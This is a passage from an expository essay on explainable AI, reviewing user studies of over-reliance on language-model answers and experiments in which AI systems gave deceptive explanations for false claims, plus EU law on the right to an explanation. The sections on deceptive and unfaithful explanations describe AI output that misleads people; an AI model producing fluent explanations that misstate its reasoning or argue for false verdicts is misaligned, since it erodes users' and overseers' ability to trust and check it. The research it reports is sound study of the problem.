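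Readers can score an explanation's wording, but only someone with access to the rule and its numbers can score its content. Mueller and colleagues recommended in their 2019 review that researchers report their participants, instructions, tasks, measures and control conditions as fully as experimental psychologists do. Without those details, "good transparency" might mean either that readers felt they understood the system or that they could predict what it would do.

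### Preferring the less accurate explanation

Preferences alone are a poor guide to the quality of an explanation. *From Explainable to Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (Meske, Brenne and colleagues, 2025) reports that healthcare professionals consistently preferred explanations that fitted their situation over technical details about the algorithm. The paper proposes a new kind of system that would answer "Why does this make sense?" instead of "How did the AI decide?"

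Its own example shows the danger. A hospital system recommends a lower dose of blood-pressure medicine, and the SHAP values are +0.12 for the patient's age, −0.08 for recent blood-pressure readings and +0.15 for kidney tests. The proposed explanation is that the readings have been good and the kidneys are showing some decline. Most nurses would find this more helpful than three numbers, but it leaves out age, which had the second-largest value. It also presents the readings and the kidney tests as two reasons for the lower dose, although their opposite signs mean they pushed the model's output in opposite directions.

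If the medical reasoning is sound, the explanation may still help a nurse judge whether the lower dose is sensible, but it would mislead a nurse who wants to know whether the system weighed the evidence properly. In *Rethinking Explainable AI*, Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025) argue that research on explainable AI provides ideal conditions for producing deceptive explanations, and they demonstrate the problem in a user study. As the blood-pressure example suggests, a developer can deceive users unintentionally by choosing the explanation they like best, which may misdescribe the model.

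### When people accept wrong answers

To measure appropriate reliance, researchers have to give people some wrong answers. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) did this with 308 US adults in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no questions with help from "Theta", a fictional language model whose responses the researchers prepared with ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity AI. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but participants didn't know how many.

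Some responses contained only the answer. Others added an explanation, links to three sources, or both. Here an explanation means supporting facts for the answer, with no claim to describe how a model reached it. The table shows how often participants gave the same answer as Theta:

| Theta's response | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
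| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | +3.0 |

Someone who relied on Theta exactly when it was right would have a difference of +100. Without sources, the differences are negative because Kim and colleagues picked questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

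Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Participants also rated the quality of the justification on a seven-point scale. Without sources, the average rating was 5.52 for right answers and 5.51 for wrong ones. Participants could apparently tell whether Theta had given reasons, but not whether those reasons supported a true answer.

Sources helped more, although 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links and ignored them. People chose whether to click, so the ones who did may have been more careful to begin with. The links also led to real and mostly accurate pages, which is not always true of the sources that language models provide.

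The best design depends on how often the model is right. If that share is *p*, the expected accuracy of the person using it is:

accuracy = *p* × (agreement when right) + (1 − *p*) × (1 − agreement when wrong)

If the model is right with probability *p*, people's expected accuracy is 0.734*p* + 0.318(1 − *p*) with sources only and 0.799*p* + 0.231(1 − *p*) with sources and an explanation. The two are equal when *p* is about 0.57. For a model that is right 90% of the time, adding the explanation would raise people's accuracy from 69% to 74%, but they would catch 23% of the model's mistakes instead of 32%.

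These figures are rough, because they come from a few hundred people answering difficult questions, and people might behave differently with a better model. Still, they show how an explanation can improve decisions on average while making mistakes harder to catch. Someone choosing a restaurant might accept that trade-off, but a bank that employs clerks to catch wrongful refusals should not.

Kim and colleagues had first watched 16 people use ChatGPT while thinking aloud. Nine of them took its responses to describe, at least to some extent, how it had reached its answers. Step-by-step solutions to maths problems and links to sources encouraged this belief. Three participants, all knowledgeable about language models, firmly rejected it, and one of them said ChatGPT was "trained to provide answers that look like an explanation". Most users would probably make the same mistake as the nine and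 believe a model's account of how it added 36 and 59.

### Convincing reasons for false claims

Explanations can also persuade people of things they would otherwise doubt. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 people rated 20 statements from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"). They then saw an AI system's verdict on each and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only "true" or "false", and others also saw a reason.

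For example, one false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, a US reproductive healthcare provider, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The AI system labelled the headline true and cited a nationwide bus tour to publicise an abortion campaign.

An earlier version of the work, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, gives the size of the effects on news headlines, in points on the five-point scale:

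| Type of headline | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of adding a reason |
|---|---|---|
| False, but called true | Belief rose by 0.71 | Rose by another 0.32 |
| True, but called false | Belief fell by 1.72 | Fell by another 0.72 |

So most of the damage came from the verdict, and the reason added considerably to it. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, wrote the reasons, and the researchers selected its better attempts. Current models can write more convincing reasons without such selection.

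Danry and colleagues also found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and they suggest that novelty or emotional content may be the reason. A simpler possibility is that people already leaned towards the truth, so honest explanations mostly confirmed what they thought and could change their ratings less. The experiment doesn't rule this out, and the researchers' registered plan did not include the comparison between deceptive and honest explanations.

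People who did well on a test of resisting their first intuition were not significantly better protected against deceptive explanations. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline's topic believed the headline slightly more after reading a deceptive explanation. The researchers didn't test what participants actually knew, so this may reflect overconfidence.

### What reduces the effect

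In both experiments, people did better when they could see a flaw in the text. Danry and colleagues checked whether each explanation, if true, would establish the verdict. A bus tour, for instance, does not establish that anyone announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". When the reasoning was invalid, belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower than when it was valid. For true headlines that the system called false, the difference was not significant.

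Kim and colleagues saw something similar when Theta's explanations contained contradictions. In one response, Theta answered that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would make Brazil's share roughly half. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, so part of the difference may come from those particular questions.

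Readers can't count on contradictions to reveal wrong answers, because a model that writes more consistently would avoid the contradictions without necessarily correcting the answers. Kim and colleagues suggest using software to detect and highlight contradictions, but it can't flag a wrong answer whose explanation is consistent.

Another remedy is to make people think before they see the AI system's recommendation. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on choosing healthy food in which restricting access to the recommendation significantly reduced overreliance. People found this more demanding, which may discourage them from using the system. A bank that asked its clerks to record their own decision first would face the same trade-off, though the extra effort seems worth it for a job that consists of checking.

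In Park and colleagues' tests with pictures, explanations helped people spot mistakes, but the participants also had the correct answer. Kim's participants had to find it themselves, as most users do. Explanations are most useful for catching errors when the reader can check them against something, such as a source, a bank statement or a patient's chart.

### What EU law requires

A refused applicant has a legal as well as a practical interest in the explanation. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. The leading case, C-203/22, began when a customer in Austria was refused a mobile phone contract. According to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the customer was refused because an automated credit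 check came back negative, and asked for the logic behind it.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the company responsible for an automated decision must describe the "procedure and principles actually applied". The person affected must be able to understand which of their personal data the system used and how. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. The court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to the counterfactual explanations proposed by Wachter and colleagues. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* adds that the explanation must enable the person to challenge the decision.

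A fluent but unfaithful text should fail this test because it doesn't describe what was "actually applied". If a lender's model used religion and the letter mentioned only debt, the applicant wouldn't know which data the model had used. A faithful printout of a random forest would also fail, because nobody could follow it.

A letter based on SHAP values can correctly report which data moved the estimate, but any advice in it, such as asking for a loan closer to 18 months, is a guess until someone reruns the model with the suggested change. Doing so would take little effort and would give the applicant the information the court had in mind.

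Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring systems, even if a clerk makes the final decision. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. An explanation with invented reasons would probably fail this requirement too, because it would misstate those elements. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

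Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so the right may take effect later in practice.

Both laws depend largely on people being dissatisfied enough to ask questions. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 65% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question when Theta gave a wrong answer without reasons or sources, compared with 28% when it gave a wrong answer with an explanation. If refused applicants react the same way, a convincing but unfaithful letter would break the rules and make a complaint less likely.
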